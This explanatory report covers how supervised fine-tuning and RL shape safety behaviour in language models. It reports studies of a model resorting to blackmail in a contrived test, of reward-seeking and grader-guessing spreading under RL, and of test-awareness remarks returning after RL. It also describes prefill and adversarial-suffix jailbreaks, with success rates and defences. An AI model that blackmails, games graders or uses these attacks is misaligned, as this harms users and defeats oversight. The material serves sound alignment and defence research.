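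Fixes can also conflict more directly. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents given different combinations of safety and helpfulness training. Safer agents were less helpful, and a linear fit between the two scores explained 77% of the variation. Training on both goals at once produced another agent on the same line, even though the data included behavior that was both safe and helpful. The conflict therefore comes partly from the training methods, which failed to pick out that behavior, and not only from tasks that force a choice between the two goals.

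### Replacing a bad example or deleting it

A developer who traces a fault to certain demonstrations can delete them or write better answers to the same prompts. Researchers have found that deletion often works badly. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes tests with 25,000 SFT examples. The researchers scored how much each example was likely to contribute to an unwanted behaviour, using methods that included a model judge and measurements of the model's internal activity. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and compared it with one retrained after removing examples at random.

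Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compared deletion with replacement. The researchers studied two faults in Gemini 3 Flash, which sometimes refused to believe that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. They trained the base version of the model on answers to 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. Both faults appeared when the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but neither appeared when the researchers used Olmo's original answers.

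The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. In 734 cases, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. The table shows what happened when they changed only those cases.

| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Doubts about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Appear |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Do not appear |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Remain |

The same pattern held for blackmail, with 540 role-play prompts. Replacing about 5% to 7% of the answers removed each fault, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind describes this as nearby behaviour leaking in to fill the gap. The remaining Gemini answers may contain milder forms of the fault, or they may suggest a character that would have it. The experiment did not show which explanation is correct.

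The blackmail result also shows that it can be hard to guess which examples matter. Using Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the dataset, increased blackmail. These were prompts where one of the models refused a request, and someone checking those refusals for mistakes would have had little reason to suspect them.

By contrast, a third fault, in which Gemini expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, became less severe with Olmo's prompts, whichever model had written the answers. Rewriting answers may therefore not fix some faults, and a developer may also need to change the mixture of prompts. The percentages may not carry over to 80 handwritten answers, but a developer still has good reason to retrain and test after deleting an example rather than assume the fault is gone.

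### What RL does to a behaviour that SFT has introduced

RL can strengthen or weaken a behaviour that SFT introduced. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an equation for predicting which will happen. The idea comes from population genetics, where a trait's spread depends on how common it is and how much advantage it brings.

During Beam's RL, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

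Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction $p$ of the answers, and those answers earn rewards $g$ standard deviations higher than the rest. Because advantages average to zero across the group, answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of $(1-p)g$, and the others have $-pg$. Each kind of answer influences training in proportion to how often it appears. The behaviour therefore gets an upward push of $p(1-p)g$, and the alternatives get an equal push downward. Together, these change the behaviour's log-odds, $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, at the rate

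$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2kg\,p(1-p)$$

where $t$ counts batches of training and $k$ is a constant that depends on the training settings. If $g$ is positive, the behaviour spreads, and if it is negative, the behaviour declines. If $g$ is close to zero, the behaviour stays about as common as it was after SFT.

The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.0196 for a behaviour that occurs 2% of the time and 0.25 for one that occurs 50% of the time, so with the same advantage, the log-odds of the common behaviour change almost 13 times as fast. The gap between their changes in frequency is even larger, because the same change in log-odds changes the frequency more near 50%. If $2kg$ is 0.1, an invented value, one batch raises the frequency of the common behaviour by about 0.6 percentage points and that of the rare one by about 0.004.

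If the advantage stays constant, the equation also gives the time needed for larger changes.

| Change in frequency | Batches needed |
|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | 435 |
| 10% to 50% | 133 |
| 50% to 90% | 133 |

RL would take 568 batches to raise the behaviour from 2% to 50%, but only 65 if SFT had first raised it to 20%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also reports these "rich-get-richer" dynamics in a simplified model of training, where the starting point strongly affects what RL strengthens.

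The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a behaviour that the reward discourages. Reducing its rate from 50% to 10% takes 133 batches, and reducing it from 10% to 2% takes another 435. RL should therefore remove a common fault fairly quickly but take much longer to remove a rare one, because the model is seldom penalised for a fault it seldom shows. A developer who relies on RL to remove the faults that remain after SFT may be left with one that is uncommon but still serious.

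### How well the predictions worked

Reflection estimated $p$ and $g$ before RL began by scoring a few dozen groups of answers. It fitted the learning constant on one completed run and used it for the others. With these values, the equation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or decline under different reward functions. Reflection used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that made Beam's answers less formulaic and removed unnecessary formatting.

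The report gives a measure of accuracy only for a companion equation, which predicts the reward itself:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = k\,\sigma_R$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. If all of a model's answers to a prompt earn the same reward, RL has no basis for favouring one over another. Across 318 training runs, the equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in reward, so it accounted for about 62% of the variation. A simpler predictor, based on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46 and accounted for about 21%. This is good evidence that the state of the model after SFT helps determine how much RL can improve it, but only indirect evidence for the equation about behaviours.

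The benefit of some revisions to the demonstrations may appear only after RL. Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its SFT conversations to be shorter and less templated. In the company's in-house comparisons before RL, the model trained on the new version scored the same as the one trained on the old version, but it improved much faster under identical RL training.

RL also made one seeded behaviour more dependable. After SFT, when Beam reasoned for longer, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the test questions it had declined to answer at low reasoning effort. After RL with the three-level reward, the share was 12%. Tasks of this kind made up only about 3% of the RL mixture.

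Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues propose a more general framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several RL pipelines and models. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* had also suggested that reward-seeking could start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training was varied enough.

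Later reinforcement learning is a problem for behaviours that matter in only a few situations. Candour about a user's novel might earn extra reward on 1% of training tasks, while guessing what the grader will score highly could earn it on nearly all of them. Guessing could then spread faster than candour, even if SFT had made candour more common at the start.

### How much is in place before RL

Reflection cites two reports, one on Gemini and one on Olmo 3, that found most alignment behaviour already in place after SFT. The first, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data. It compared them with the production models, which had also been through RL and other training.

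The SFT-only and production models scored very similarly on tests covering ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also compared the models on 50,000 prompts from real users. They concluded that SFT is a good stage for changing Gemini's behaviour, but warned that the result might not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini.

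One reader suggested that Google's RL for safety might have been ineffective, in which case the result would reflect Google's training more than RL in general. Others asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining, and whether the SFT data included answers written by a model given special instructions. If it did, SFT could have passed on the results of other kinds of training.

Reflection agreed that the SFT model helps predict later behaviour, but found that RL can dramatically change how common a behaviour is. The equation could reconcile this with the Gemini result. If Gemini's RL neither rewarded nor penalised the tested behaviours, $g$ was near zero and they would have stayed as they were after SFT. Nobody has measured $g$ for Gemini in these reports, so this explanation is a guess.

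Preference training changed Olmo 3 more noticeably. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* tracked the 7-billion-parameter version through its training and found that values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then fell during preference training (DPO). Most of the fall came from the model refusing less often. That could be an improvement if the model had been refusing harmless requests. However, Ai2, which develops Olmo, describes experiments by the interpretability company Goodfire in which preference training also made the model comply more with harmful requests. The same training improved the model's general abilities, so a developer who checked only those would have approved the new version.

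Developers may be able to predict some of these losses. The Olmo study compared the model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected answers in the DPO data, and used the difference to estimate how each value would change. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.74. The researchers think the method was mostly detecting the change in refusals, so it may be less useful for subtler values.

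A behaviour that one stage suppresses can also return in the next. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model wrote that it might be taking part in a test. SFT made such remarks much more common, probably because the SFT answers contained them, particularly on safety prompts. DPO nearly eliminated them, so a test at that point would have suggested that the problem was solved, but RL made them more common again.

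### Safety in the first few words

Training that mainly changes how an answer begins can also leave refusals easy to bypass. Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that safety training changes the first few tokens of a model's answer much more than the later ones, and called the result shallow alignment. Lin and colleagues had already found that training changes ordinary answers most at the start.

One likely reason is that SFT changes a model mostly where the demonstrations differ from what it would have written anyway. A base model may rarely open its answer to a harmful request with "I can't", but given those words, it can already predict the rest of the refusal. The model learns to start refusing but gets little training in stopping after it has started to comply.

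An attacker can exploit this with a prefill attack, which supplies the start of the answer, such as "Sure, here are the steps", and has the model continue. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026). The attack succeeded 47.5% of the time when they supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer.

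Bach and colleagues also measured how far the aligned model's token probabilities differed from the base model's. On harmful requests, the difference fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later. They attribute this to early tokens influencing training more, since every later prediction depends on them. That may contribute, but the simpler explanation also fits.

Their first remedy changes how the model writes, without further training. At each step, the program lowers the score of every token that the base model favours more than the aligned model does. The penalty is

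$$\text{penalty}(v) = \alpha\,\big(z_{\text{base}}(v) - z_{\text{aligned}}(v)\big)$$

where $z(v)$ is the score a model gives to token $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This reduced the attack's success from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most benchmark scores changed little, although accuracy on ToxiGen, which concerns toxic language, fell from 53.3% to 48.6%. The method also requires running both models at once.

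Qi and colleagues had instead added training examples in which the answer begins by complying with a harmful request and then turns into a refusal. Someone writing a small dataset can do the same by putting the harmful opening in the context and leaving it out of the loss, so that the model learns only to recover from it.

Bach and colleagues developed a training method that uses 330 harmful requests with answers and a set of school mathematics problems. The model learns to match token scores calculated as 1.2 times the aligned model's score minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates the effect of the original safety training. If the aligned model scores a token 3 and the base model scores it 5, the target is 2.6. On harmful answers, the method also penalises the 100 tokens that the base model scores highest relative to the aligned model.

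They compared the two approaches on Llama 2 7B Chat. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. In the second attack, a program searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply.

| Training | Harmful opening supplied | Added string |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 23.0% | 51.0% |
| Qi and colleagues' recovery examples | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Bach and colleagues' method | 0.5% | 0.4% |

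Most of the improvement came from the recovery examples alone, which is encouraging for people who write demonstrations by hand. The results for added strings varied widely on the original model, so the exact size of that improvement is uncertain. Both methods depend on the model recognising the request as harmful, which LIMA apparently failed to do with the request about the neighbour's barking dog.

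Further fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. A developer who adds demonstrations for another purpose therefore needs to repeat the safety tests, including tests that supply the first words of a harmful answer.
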